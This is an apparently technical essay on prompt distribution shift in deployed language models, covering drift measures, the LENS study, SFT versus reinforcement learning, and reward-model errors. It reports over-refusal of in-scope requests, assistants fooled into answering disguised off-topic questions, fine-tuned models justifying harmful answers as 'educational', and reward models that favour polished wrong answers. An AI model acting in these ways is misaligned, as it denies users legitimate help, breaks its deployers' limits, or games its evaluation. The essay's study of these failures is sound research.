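BLEU, a metric from machine translation, compares the wording of two sets of prompts. It computes the fraction of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in one set that also occur in the other. It then takes the geometric mean of the four fractions and applies a penalty if the sets differ in length. BLEU takes little compute and needs no model, but it rates "draft a will" and "write a testament" as almost unrelated. It also rates prompts that share a template as similar, even if users fill the template with different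 subjects.

Templates and prolific users may also explain part of the geography result. Among the typical prompts that Seegmiller and Preum published, two from Pennsylvania ask for scripts about American college sports, and two from Massachusetts ask for "vividly detailed" stories. These similarities seem more likely to come from a couple of devoted users than from differences between the states. Each place needed only 6,000 prompts, so a few people could have supplied many of them. The Paris sample also contains a prompt in French, although Seegmiller and Preum meant to keep only English prompts. California and Tokyo, by contrast, scored 0.54 on MAUVE, about the same as the average shift over time.

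### Finding new subjects in live traffic

A developer can learn from a single distance that prompts have changed, but not what the new ones are about. With clusters, though, if one holds 0.1% of the fine-tuning prompts and 3% of this week's traffic, the developer can read a few of its prompts and name the subject. MAUVE computes these fractions, then combines them into one score.

In *WILDVIS*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built a public tool that shows clusters of conversations on a map. It embeds the user's first message in each conversation and places similar conversations close together. When they compared two public collections of chatbot conversations, they found an isolated group of requests for Midjourney prompts in WildChat and groups of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Some clusters on a single map of all languages formed around the language instead of the subject,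 so they also drew a separate map for each language. Without separate maps, a developer might mistake a cluster of Portuguese conversations for a new subject and overlook what the users were asking.

The map shows 1,500 conversations per collection at a time, so a subject with 0.1% of the traffic would appear as one or two dots. Deng and colleagues intend the tool for exploration rather than final counts. To find small subjects, a developer has to cluster far more prompts than a person can look at.

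Companies also have to do this without their staff reading private conversations. In Anthropic's system, described in *Clio* (2024), separate language models extract what the user wanted from each conversation, turn these requests into embeddings for clustering, summarize each cluster, and check the summaries for private information. The system also drops any cluster with too few conversations or users; *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how private details might still leak from such summaries, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. This protects the only person asking about a rare illness, but it also hides a new subject in its first days. *Clio* offers no formal guarantee of privacy because its summaries are free text. *Urania* (2025) offers one, partly by describing clusters only with keywords that several conversations share.

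Microsoft watches its office software with fixed labels instead of clusters. As Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, explain, the company's engineers can't read users' prompts. Inside the protected system, a language model labels each interaction with traits such as intent, tone and subject. Simple counts add others, such as length and language, for 21 traits in all. Only the labels leave the system. For each trait, the engineers then calculate

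$$a = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d(\text{traffic},\ \text{test set})}{\text{average } d \text{ after shuffling the test set's shares}}\right),$$

where $d$ is a distance between the two histograms. An alignment of 1 means that the shares match exactly, and 0 means that the test set resembles real traffic no better than if someone had assigned its shares to the labels at random. The overall score is a weighted average that discounts overlapping traits.

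By this score, Microsoft's hand-made test set for creating Excel files had an alignment of 0.284 with a week of real traffic in April 2026. A new set of about 1,000 synthetic prompts, which the engineers sampled to match the traffic, reached 0.917. An LLM judge rated the same product's accuracy at 4.29 out of 5 on the old set and 3.71 on the new one. Levit and colleagues conclude that the old set overstated the product's quality. That is probably right, but a language model wrote the new prompts, and they could be harder for some reason other than their mix of traits.

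Fixed labels make it easy to compare one month with the next. But the scheme has only 21 subject labels, so smart contracts would have to share one with another subject. OpenAI's published counts have the same problem. A developer would benefit from using both methods, with clusters to discover subjects and labels to track them afterwards.

### Flagging single prompts

Some detectors score each prompt as it arrives, so that a product can route an unfamiliar one to a person or a stronger model. A simple version measures how far the prompt's embedding is from its nearest neighbours in a pool of familiar prompts. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) does this for language models that choose among fixed options. Nearest neighbours work better here than the average distance behind the Δ-score. A prompt on a rare subject that the fine-tuning data covers is close to a few prompts in the pool but far from most of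 them, so the average would make it look unfamiliar. *SHIFT-JEV* also monitors the stream of decisions for changes, with alarm levels set so that at most 5% of streams without a shift cause a false alarm.

Researchers have built detectors for reward models too. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* borrowed the energy score from image classification. For a prompt with two answers, A and B, to which the reward model gives scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, it is

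$$S = -\log\left(e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}\right).$$

A high energy score is supposed to indicate an unfamiliar input. A classifier's outputs tend to be larger when an input resembles its training examples, so low outputs, which produce a high energy score, suggest that the input resembles none of them. The method needs only the reward model's scores, so developers can use it when a company won't release the training data or the model's internals.

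The test used an older open reward model that judged English summaries. When the prompts were translated into French, Spanish or German, the detector's AUROC was 63%. AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar case above a random familiar one, so guessing would score 50%. Translating the answers gave 73%, and translating both gave 77%. A threshold that lets through 95% of ordinary English cases would also let through 71.5% of the cases with translated prompts, assuming the usual definition of that statistic.

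Some of this weakness probably comes from the Bradley–Terry loss. The energy score depends on the overall level of the reward scores, which this loss doesn't directly train. Moving a pair of scores from 2 and 0 down to −2 and −4 leaves the loss unchanged but raises the energy score from about −2.1 to 1.9. Two bad answers to a familiar prompt could also get low scores and be wrongly flagged as a shift. The shift may have been mild too. The reward model's accuracy fell by only two points on translated prompts, and the paper suggests that multilingual pretraining may have made the translations look fairly familiar.

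Newer detectors use more than the two scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal values for ordinary prompts and answers. The prediction error should rise on unfamiliar text, and the method lowers the reward as the error grows. Training the second network requires only prompts and the language model's own answers, not human comparisons. The detector worked reasonably well even when those prompts weren't the ones used to train the reward model.

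Other reward models also estimate the uncertainty of their scores. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares designs that return a score $r$ and an uncertainty $u$, giving a range from $r - \beta u$ to $r + \beta u$, where $\beta$ sets how cautious to be. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) gets the uncertainty either from ten scores for the same answer or by prompting a model to give an interval. Wide disagreement among scores is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence, since ten reward models built on the same base model and the same comparisons can make the same mistakes. These methods use more information than the energy score, so they ought to do better on translated prompts, but measuring the difference would require testing them all on the same prompts.

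Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms while a subject is rare. Suppose it catches 80% of prompts on a new subject and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the subject makes up 1% of 10,000 prompts, the detector flags 80 prompts on the subject and 495 others, so about one flag in seven is correct. If the subject grows to 10%, nearly two flags in three are correct, and the share of all prompts flagged rises from 5.8% to 12.5%. A developer can notice that rise long before individual flags become reliable.

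### Why the average hides the problem

Suppose a model's answers are good 90% of the time on old subjects and 60% of the time on a new one. With the new subject at 1% of traffic, the overall rate is 0.99 × 90% + 0.01 × 60% = 89.7%. If the subject grows to 10% of traffic, the overall rate is 87%. Bad answers about the new subject have grown tenfold and now make up almost a third of all bad answers, but the overall rate has dropped by less than three points. If the developer meanwhile improves the old subjects from 90% to 93%, the overall rate returns to 89.7% and the dashboard shows no change.

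A drop of 2.7 points is also hard to detect by grading random samples. A developer would need to grade more than 1,100 answers before the shift and as many again after it for the expected drop to reach twice its standard error. But if the developer grades 100 answers on the new subject alone, the result will probably be between 50% and 70%, well below 90%.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to track errors when human labels are scarce. Another model labels most of the answers, and a few human labels are used to correct its bias. Suppose the labelling model marks 20% of a large batch as wrong. On a small sample that people also check, it marks 22% as wrong and people mark 30%. The model's rate is 8 points too low on that sample, so the corrected estimate for the batch is 20 + (30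 − 22) = 28%. The method raises an alarm when there is strong statistical evidence that the average error rate since launch has risen above a set limit.

In a test of the alarm, a small model answered quiz questions, with one human-labelled and 15 unlabelled questions at each step. From step 200, the test included questions too hard for the model. The true error rate crossed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with step 530 when it used only human labels. It was slow partly because it used an average since launch, which included all the good answers from before the change. Using GPT-4.1 to label the answers brought the alarm forward to about step 450.

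The correction is also an average, though. If the checked sample contains 100 answers and only one concerns smart contracts, a developer can't tell from it whether the labelling model rates answers on that subject far too highly.

None of the distances between prompts can replace those labels. Zhang and colleagues point out that a statistical change isn't necessarily harmful, and that methods without any labels depend on assumptions that are hard to check. Seegmiller and Preum found that prompts differed less between user groups than over time on all four measures, yet models fine-tuned on another group's prompts lost about twice as many comparisons as models fine-tuned on older prompts (87% against 44%). In Microsoft's data, only seven of the 21 traits reliably predicted whether users gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down, so a large change in some of the others might hardly matter to users.

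Concept shift can do harm even when there is no measurable distance between the old and new prompts. After a change in the rules on labelling AI-made adverts, MAUVE could stay near its random baseline and every detector of unfamiliar prompts could miss the change. To find the outdated answers, the developer has to pick out prompts on that subject and have someone who knows the current rule grade the answers.

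## What happens to a model's answers when prompts shift?

In their study, LENS, Seegmiller and Preum compared distance measures and also tested whether models answer worse once the prompts have shifted. They fine-tuned small models on one slice of WildChat and gave them prompts from another. They then compared each model's answers head to head with those of an "oracle", a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on prompts like the test prompts. If training on a different slice did no harm, the two would win about equally often.

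Each setting in LENS pairs a training slice with a test slice. The 192 settings are the same comparisons across time, user group and place that the distance measures covered. They use only 27 different training sets, of 10,000 prompts each (5,000 for places). (The abstract's figure of 4.68 million training prompts counts a set again for every setting that uses it.) Three base models were fine-tuned on each set, making 81 models, which learned to imitate the answers that OpenAI's models had given in WildChat. Training was a single pass with LoRA, a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. In each setting, the model and the oracle answered the same 100 prompts, and GPT-4o picked the better answer or declared a tie.

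| Test prompts differ by | Lost to the oracle | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44.4% | 37.1% | 15.9% |
| User group | 87.2% | 1.8% | 9.3% |
| Geography | 88.2% | 1.0% | 8.8% |

(The rows fall two or three points short of 100%, presumably because the judge sometimes gave no usable verdict.)

Seegmiller and Preum's abstract, published in July 2026 in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting, sums this up as "73% average loss". That is the mean share of comparisons lost, not a 73% fall in quality. The judge decides which answer is better, but not by how much. If the oracle's answers all deserved 81 marks out of 100 and the other model's all deserved 80, the loss rate could be 100%. The figure is easy to misread. A newsletter article, *What Distribution Shift Looks Like in Everyday LLM Use*, repeats it as a "73 percent average performance loss",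 though it also warns that this isn't a universal failure rate.

The average also combines two very different results. For shifts over time, the oracle won 54.5% of comparisons, excluding ties, which is a lead of 0.18 points under the Bradley–Terry formula. For shifts between user groups, its lead was 3.9 points.

### How far to trust the LENS losses

User groups differed less than time periods on all four distance measures, yet they produced twice the losses. The choice of oracles explains some of this. To test on month 5, for example, Seegmiller and Preum might train the model on months 0 to 2 and the oracle on months 0 to 5. The months are equal in size, so about half of the oracle's prompts come from the same three months as the model's, and only a sixth come from month 5. In a user-group setting, by contrast, all of the oracle's prompts come from the test group and none of the model's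 do. The oracle therefore has a much bigger advantage between user groups than over time, so the 44% and the 87% aren't comparable.

Could the oracles simply have had better training data? WildChat's answers come from both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, according to Ai2, the institute that hosts the dataset, and a group that mostly used GPT-4 would supply better answers to imitate. But LENS tests every pair of user groups in both directions. A model with better training data would win on its own group's prompts and on the other group's too, so the average loss rate would stay near the middle. Instead, almost every model won at home and lost away. The advantage must come from some match between the oracle's training data and the test. (Over time, this argument doesn't work, because the oracle always has the newer data.)

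The loss rates are also suspiciously similar across user-group settings. Their standard deviation was two to four points, depending on the base model, and chance alone would produce about three points with 100 prompts per setting. The choice of groups therefore made almost no difference, even though some pairs were much closer than others. There is slightly more sign of a link between prompt similarity and loss rate in the geographic settings, where a model trained on prompts from Tokyo lost 77% of comparisons on the similar prompts from California. But that pair was about as close on MAUVE as the average pair of time periods, where models lost 44%.

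If prompt shift caused the loss, the loss should depend on the size of the shift. A large, nearly constant loss looks more like the result of an advantage that every oracle shares. One possible advantage is that the oracles had trained on other prompts from the test users. Seegmiller and Preum removed duplicate prompts and kept the test prompts out of the oracle's training set, but they sampled both sets from the same pool, so one person's prompts could end up in both. Some of those prompts would be nearly identical. For example, variations of a template that asks for a very short chat reply and nothing but the raw message appeared several times in the small sample they read by hand. An oracle trained on many variations of that template would do well on another.

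Templates alone probably can't explain the result, though. If the oracle won every comparison on templated prompts, and comparisons on the other prompts split as they did over time, templates would have to make up 77% of the test prompts to produce an 87% loss rate, and 95% to reduce the wins to 2%. Even the later version of WildChat, with its bursts of automated traffic, was only 39% templated. People who return to the same TV show or coursework without using a template could add to the effect.

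The French prompt in the supposedly English Paris sample can't explain much of the losses either, though a model trained only on English might answer it in English and lose for that reason. Of the 72 geography settings, 20 pair two American places and so don't involve Paris. Loss rates varied so little across all the settings that the average for these 20 must have been roughly 80% or more.

LLM judges can favour an answer because of its position. Seegmiller and Preum told GPT-4o, their judge, to ignore the order, but they don't mention repeating comparisons with the order reversed. A position bias of a few points could produce the whole gap between 44% and 37% for shifts over time, although it wouldn't explain why models lost more as their training data got older. It couldn't produce the gap between 87% and 2%, because the same judge rated the models nearly even for shifts over time.

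LENS lacks the control that would separate these explanations. Seegmiller and Preum compared random splits of WildChat to measure how much shift arises by chance, but they don't report a head-to-head comparison of models fine-tuned on two random splits. A more revealing control would split the people in one user group into two halves, train a model on each half's prompts, and test both models on new prompts from the first half. If the model trained on the second half still lost 87% of the time, the cause would be familiarity with particular people, not the difference between groups. Outsiders couldn't easily run this test on the same splits as of May 2026, because the repository for the dataset code, Seegmiller and Preum's *pkseeg/lens* (2026), contained only a short description and the words "Code TBD".

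The evidence supports only fairly modest conclusions. Fine-tuning on prompts that match the test produces answers that GPT-4o prefers, at least in small models with light training. OpenAI's comparison of customers' prompts with FLAN and T0 also supports this. Older prompts seem to lose value slowly, and the loss was small within about a year. But the 87% and 88% figures are poor estimates of what happens when new people arrive. LENS concludes that the ability to follow instructions doesn't transfer, but showing this would require comparing the mismatched models with the base models before fine-tuning. A model could lose 87% of comparisons to the oracle and still have improved a great deal over its base model.

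### Bigger models and broader data

In LENS, doubling the model's size barely changed how often it lost to its oracle. Qwen2.5 7B lost 87.8% of its user-group comparisons and Qwen2.5 14B lost 89.2%, and the figures for time and geography were just as close. Because each model faced an oracle of its own size, the result shows that matching data helps both models about equally. The 14B model may still have given better answers throughout, and it might even have beaten the 7B oracle on unfamiliar prompts.

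Seegmiller and Preum didn't test frontier models or deliberately mixed training sets. Their time settings come closest to testing whether broad training data helps, since each training set in them includes every kind of user and place. The models in those settings did almost as well as oracles trained on newer prompts. We'd expect this if broad training data protects a model from shifts, but overlap between the training sets would also keep the gap small.

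*FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of specialist problems in materials research, tests much larger models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7%, ahead of the open models DeepSeek V4 Pro (47.6%) and GLM-5.3 (45.0%). Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, scored 36.7% as released and 55.4% after further training on materials research. The higher score is statistically level with GPT-6 Astra's.

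Training on data from the right subject can make up for a model being much smaller. This doesn't explain why GPT-6 Astra misses nearly half the marks. OpenAI may have fine-tuned it on plenty of materials science, and the problems may just be hard. The benchmark may also be closer to the specialised model's training data than a working scientist's questions would be.

The LessWrong post *tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* describes a smaller test of a shift that happens in practice, from chat to coding agents. Models trained on WildChat to write realistic user prompts had to produce prompts like 45 that one author had sent to Claude Code. All the models did worse than on WildChat-style prompts, though a fine-tuned DeepSeek V3.1 Base, a very large model, held up best. The task was to imitate users rather than answer them, but a strong base model plausibly reduces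 the loss in both tasks without eliminating it.

Size may also affect what a model learns from its fine-tuning data. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned base models of several sizes on the same 20,480 maths problems, each with a long written-out solution. The stronger models improved at code and science as well as maths. The weaker ones improved little or got worse, sometimes even at maths, and their answers grew longer. Ren and colleagues suggest that the strong models learned habits such as checking a step and abandoning an approach that isn't working, while the weak ones learned only to write at length.

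### Does reinforcement learning carry over better?

LENS used only supervised fine-tuning. Many researchers believe that reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own scored answers instead of imitating supplied ones, carries over better to unfamiliar prompts. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) traces the idea to Chu and colleagues, who compared the two methods in 2025 on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. They concluded that models tend to memorise their training data under supervised fine-tuning and generalise under reinforcement learning. *Reasoning Before Translation* finds the same advantage in its experiments on legal translation. It also cites other experiments on sorting documents and on medical multiple-choice questions, where reinforcement learning was 8 points more accurate on unfamiliar data.

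Two papers look into why. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares models' internal features (patterns of activity that researchers can identify and switch on or off) after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning quickly added highly specialised features, while reinforcement learning changed the model more gradually and kept most of what the base model had. Switching off a small set of features made the reinforcement-trained model worse, and amplifying the same set in the base model improved it on tasks it hadn't trained on. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) studies prompts that combine familiar parts in a new way. Supervised fine-tuning led models to reproduce combinations that were common in training, which reinforcement learning mostly avoided.

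Comparisons with reinforcement learning have often been unfair to supervised fine-tuning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of the apparent memorising to "frozen" prompts, where every training example words its instructions in the same way. A model can ignore instructions that never change in training, and it then fails when they do change. Supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's decision-making tasks when the training data included varied prompts and written-out reasoning.

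Training time can also affect whether gains carry over to other subjects. Ren and colleagues repeated the standard experiment by giving a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model one pass through their maths problems. As usual, the model got much better at maths and improved little or not at all elsewhere. When they trained for eight passes, scores in other subjects first dipped, then recovered and rose above the starting point. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the model went from 44.1% before fine-tuning to 63.3%.

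They also separated repetition from extra computation. With the same number of training steps and the same batch size, one pass through 20,000 problems gave 46.8% on that test, and eight passes through 2,500 problems gave 59.9%. LENS used a single pass, so it may have caught its models before much had carried over. (Ordinary chatbot answers are probably easier to learn than long mathematical reasoning, so the dip may be shorter or absent.)

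Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that the usual comparison between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning gives the two methods different amounts of data. In their reinforcement learning runs, the model made eight attempts at each maths problem, while the usual supervised comparison gives it one correct solution per problem. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on maths in several ways and tested it on twelve kinds of general reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and supervised fine-tuning with one solution per problem scored lower than that.

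Matching the number of correct attempts, about 39,000, closed most of the gap. Adding 98,000 attempts that ended in a wrong answer closed the rest, perhaps because many of them contain useful steps. When Hou and colleagues also varied the source of the solutions, supervised fine-tuning performed better.

Their explanation supports the case for varied training data. They had a model label the method used in each solution and found 138 methods, most of them rare. Larger training sets included more of the rare methods, and models fine-tuned on them used those methods more often on the general reasoning tests and solved more problems with them.

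However, 90% of the solutions in the mixture that beat reinforcement learning came from the model that Hou and colleagues had already trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning passed on what that model had found, so a developer couldn't skip reinforcement learning and expect the same result from this recipe.

Reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a skill will carry over, either. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models that others had trained with reinforcement learning, mostly on maths and code, with the models they started from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the subjects of the training data and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. A coding model with 7 billion parameters had a large effect on both averages, gaining 30 points on familiar subjects and losing 23 on others. If each model counts equally, it accounts for 1.3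 of the 3.19 points lost.

Hu and colleagues then trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one on maths, one on code and one on knowledge-heavy subjects, using 40,000 problems for each. Training on maths improved results in code, and training on code improved results in maths, but neither helped with law, finance or medicine. Training on knowledge-heavy subjects helped with maths and code, but gains in one such subject carried over poorly to others. If this pattern holds for larger models, reinforcement learning on ordinary code should help with smart contracts but do little to improve answers about rules on AI-generated content.

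Much of the reported advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from its training data, which contains many varied attempts at each problem, written by the model itself. The advantage was also reported on problems with checkable answers, where a verifier can supply the reward. Many requests to chatbots, such as for a wedding toast or advice about a landlord, have no verifier. Reinforcement learning on those prompts depends on a reward model, which must also handle unfamiliar prompts.

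### The forms that failure takes

A model that loses a comparison in LENS may have invented a fact, refused when it shouldn't have, or just written a duller story. A developer would handle each of these differently, so it helps to know which occur.

Prompts can shift when a company gives a model a single job and people use it for something else. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) set up 21 assistants, including ones for a bank, a personnel department and booking medical appointments. Each had written instructions on what to answer and what to decline. The assistants received 50 questions within their job and 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects. Lei and colleagues also had a model disguise every exam question as a request within the job, while keeping its content.

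| Model | Job questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
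| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The twelve open models in the main English comparison refused an average of 70% of plain off-topic questions and 26% of disguised ones. The flagship closed models of 2025 did far better. Size helped less reliably among open models: with reasoning switched off, Qwen3 8B refused 46% of disguised questions, a much higher share than the 235-billion-parameter version did. Models were also more likely to answer off-topic questions after they had already answered one. Llama 3.3 70B's refusal rate for plain off-topic questions to the personnel assistant fell from 99.6% to 53% after it answered a single disguised question.

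Lei and colleagues conclude that letting a model reason before it answers makes it easier to fool. Their averages support this, but the results varied by model. Of the seven Qwen3 models they tested with and without reasoning, five refused fewer plain off-topic questions with reasoning and two refused many more. For instance, reasoning raised the 30-billion-parameter model's refusal rate from 82% to 99.5%.

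This problem differs from unfamiliarity because a general model can answer exam questions like these, and it fails by answering them in a role where it shouldn't. Few real customers would disguise a chemistry question as a request to book an appointment, so the column for plain questions is probably the better guide to ordinary drift. Real drift can also be subtler, as when a bank's customers begin to ask about smart contracts and the model's instructions don't mention them.

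Needless refusal is the reverse mistake. GPT-4o mini turned away 35% of questions that belonged to its job, and Mistral 24B turned away 27%. Three people had agreed that each of these questions was within the assistant's instructions. Lei and colleagues' overall score partly hides this, because it combines the share of job questions accepted, $A$, with the average refusal rate for off-topic questions, $R$:

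$$\text{score} = \frac{2AR}{A + R}.$$

Mistral 24B gets 80%, the best of the twelve open models, although more than a quarter of legitimate customers would get nothing.

Models that rarely refuse can still refuse important questions. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 20 models on some 530 questions about the rules that govern soldiers, and the highest refusal rate was 1.7%, or nine questions. The refusals tended to concern serious matters, such as when troops may open fire and how they must treat detainees. Nine questions are too few to establish a pattern, but an average refusal rate would not reveal even a possible one.

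Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals that a developer wants to keep. After long training on maths solutions, Ren and colleagues' models reasoned better in other subjects but complied more often with harmful requests. The models wrote justifications such as "for educational purposes" in their reasoning and then gave the harmful answer, although the maths data contained no examples of this. Training on the same solutions with the reasoning removed weakened refusals much less, so the cause seems to be the habit of reasoning at length rather than the subject.

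A model may also apply an old style to a new task. Hou and colleagues' results seem to include a clear case. The model trained on one maths solution per problem, written by a stronger model, scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would score about 10%. Ignorance alone wouldn't push a score that far below guessing. More likely, the model ended its answers the way the maths solutions did, and the grading program couldn't find the answer letter.

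The reinforcement-trained model scored 45.7% on the same test. That difference alone is worth 3.7 points in the twelve-test average, so some of the apparent gap in reasoning may be a gap in formatting. Someone who asks a quick question and gets a page of worked steps can still find the answer, but a grading program that expects a single letter can't.

Prompts in WildChat changed over time in a way that could lead to this failure. In the pairs that Seegmiller and Preum read, earlier prompts tended to be short and casual ("Make up sentences with this word: impartial"), while later ones were longer and specified headings, structure and format. A model fine-tuned on the earlier prompts would have been trained on fewer examples of such specifications. However, they read only 30 pairs when comparing prompts across time, and chose pairs that showed the contrast strongly, so the pattern needs further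 study to establish how common it is.

Confident errors are the most worrying failure because the user gets no warning. *ARMOR 2025* gives indirect evidence of how common wrong answers are compared with refusals. Qwen3 Next 80B, the model with the highest refusal rate, had an average accuracy of 82.4%. If refusals count as failures, about nine in ten of its failures were wrong answers. We don't know how confident those answers sounded, or how much military law the model's fine-tuning data contained.

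A model can become less accurate on a new subject and still be well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on old subjects and 60% on a new one. If its stated confidence also drops from 90% to 60%, users know to check its answers. If its stated confidence stays at 90%, users expect 10 wrong answers in 100 and get 40. To find out which happens, developers have to record confidence and correctness together, separately for familiar and unfamiliar subjects.

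None of the experiments in this section tested whether models say when they are unsure. Ren and colleagues come closest, with two tests of truthfulness before and after fine-tuning on maths. On HaluEval, which asks a model to spot made-up content in a text, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score rose from 54.7% to 72.8%, and two other models improved by similar amounts. That is a real gain outside maths, but spotting made-up content is a different skill from expressing uncertainty.

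The other test is TruthfulQA, which consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. Ren and colleagues' main table reports helpfulness scores on this test, and all three models improved. An answer such as "I don't know" is honest but not very helpful, so a model could raise its helpfulness score by giving such answers less often.

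## Why do reward models misjudge answers to unfamiliar prompts, and by how much?

A reward model learns from people's choices between answers, without being given a definition of a good answer, and it comes to rely on any feature that helped predict those choices. Some of these features depend on whether the answer is correct, such as a reference to the right law or a proof step that follows from the one before. Others depend only on presentation. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, confident wording and template-like phrases, and *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* adds an agreeable tone.

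On an unfamiliar subject, a reward model may fail to recognize whether an answer is correct but still reward polish in full. Headings and confident wording look much the same in an answer about pensions as in one about tax, but finding a mistake about pensions takes some knowledge of the subject.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a reward model scores each answer with

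$$r = \text{correctness cue} + 0.5 \times \text{polish}.$$

Suppose a reward model scores an answer by adding its correctness cue to half its polish. A correct but plain answer with a correctness cue of 2 and a polish of 1 scores 2.5, while a wrong but well-presented answer with a cue of 0 and a polish of 2 scores 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this lead of 1.5 gives the correct answer a 0.82 probability of winning. If the subject is unfamiliar and the correctness cue is 0 for both answers, the scores become 0.5 and 1. The correct answer's probability of winning falls to 0.38, so the reward model ranks the wrong answer first.

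A developer couldn't tell this from the scores alone, because a plain wrong answer on a familiar subject would also score 0.5, and a polished one would also score 1.

The reward model can prefer the wrong answer even when it picks up part of the correctness cue. If it picks up a fraction $k$ of the cue, the right answer's lead is $2k - 0.5$. At $k = 0.5$, the right answer still wins with probability 0.62, but below $k = 0.25$ the wrong answer scores higher. If the two answers were equally polished, losing the cue would only lower the reward model's accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing. Average accuracy on a new subject should therefore fall below 50% only if the wrong answers there tend to be more polished.

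### Why polish counts at all

Careless human judges who reward length for its own sake may be part of the problem, but better judges wouldn't fully solve it. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) argue in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* that training on comparisons makes a model rely on every feature that correlates with real quality in the training data, even if every comparison is correct and the data is unlimited.

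The loss function helps explain why. Suppose people always choose the correct answer, and the reward model scores it two points higher for being correct. The loss for the pair is about 0.13. If the correct answer is also more polished, and the reward model adds half a point to its lead for that, the loss falls to about 0.08. So when preferred answers are more polished on average, training tends to give polish some weight, even though people never chose an answer for its polish.

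The post summarises a conference paper by Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, which identifies two ways a misleading cue can gain weight. The cue can be more common in preferred answers, or it can correlate with the features that make an answer good. The theorems cover log-linear models, where features add up with fixed weights, much as in the invented score above.

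Whether correctness carries over to a new subject depends on how the underlying language model represents it. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how one training step on a pair of answers changes the score of some other answer $\bar y$ to some other prompt $\bar x$:

$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h(\bar x, \bar y),\; h(x, y^+) - h(x, y^-) \big\rangle.$$

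Here $h$ is the list of numbers with which the language model represents a prompt and its answer, $y^+$ is the preferred answer in the training pair, and $y^-$ is the rejected one. The angle brackets denote multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The learning rate $\eta$ and the factor $g$ are both positive, and $g$ is larger when the reward model currently ranks the pair wrongly. The formula assumes that training doesn't change the lists.

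Suppose each list had only three entries: correctness about tax, correctness about pensions, and polish. In a training pair about tax, the preferred answer leads by (2, 0, 1). A right but plain answer about pensions is (0, 2, 1), and its product with that lead is 1. A wrong but polished one is (0, 0, 2), and its product is 2. Training on the tax pair therefore raises the wrong pension answer's score twice as much as the right one's. If the language model instead used a single entry for correctness on both subjects, the right answer's product would be 5 and the wrong one's would still be 2. Real lists have thousands of entries, and few of those entries have such clear meanings.

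A reward model can apparently apply a broad distinction, such as harmful versus harmless, to subjects it wasn't trained on. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a reward model trained on 1,000 pairs of medical answers to favour the harmful answer in each pair. On seven other subjects, it scored the harmful answer higher in 86% of pairs on average. The figure was 97% for legal advice but only 55% for relationships. The distinction between a current and an outdated pension rule is much more specific, and seems less likely to carry over.

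### How selection makes the error worse

A single misranked pair does little harm. But developers use reward models to choose among many answers or to train the model that writes them, and both uses favour answers that the reward model overrates.

With the same invented scores, suppose that 60% of a model's answers to a prompt are right but plain, and 40% are wrong but polished. In best-of-$n$ selection, the model writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If the reward model detects correctness, the developer keeps a right answer whenever there is at least one. The chance of that is $1 - 0.4^n$, or 97% with four answers. If it doesn't, the polished wrong answers score higher, so the developer keeps a right answer only when all $n$ are right. The chance of that is $0.6^n$, which is 13% with four answers and 0.03% with sixteen.

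Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. The objective with the KL penalty has an exact solution, in which the trained model gives each answer a probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

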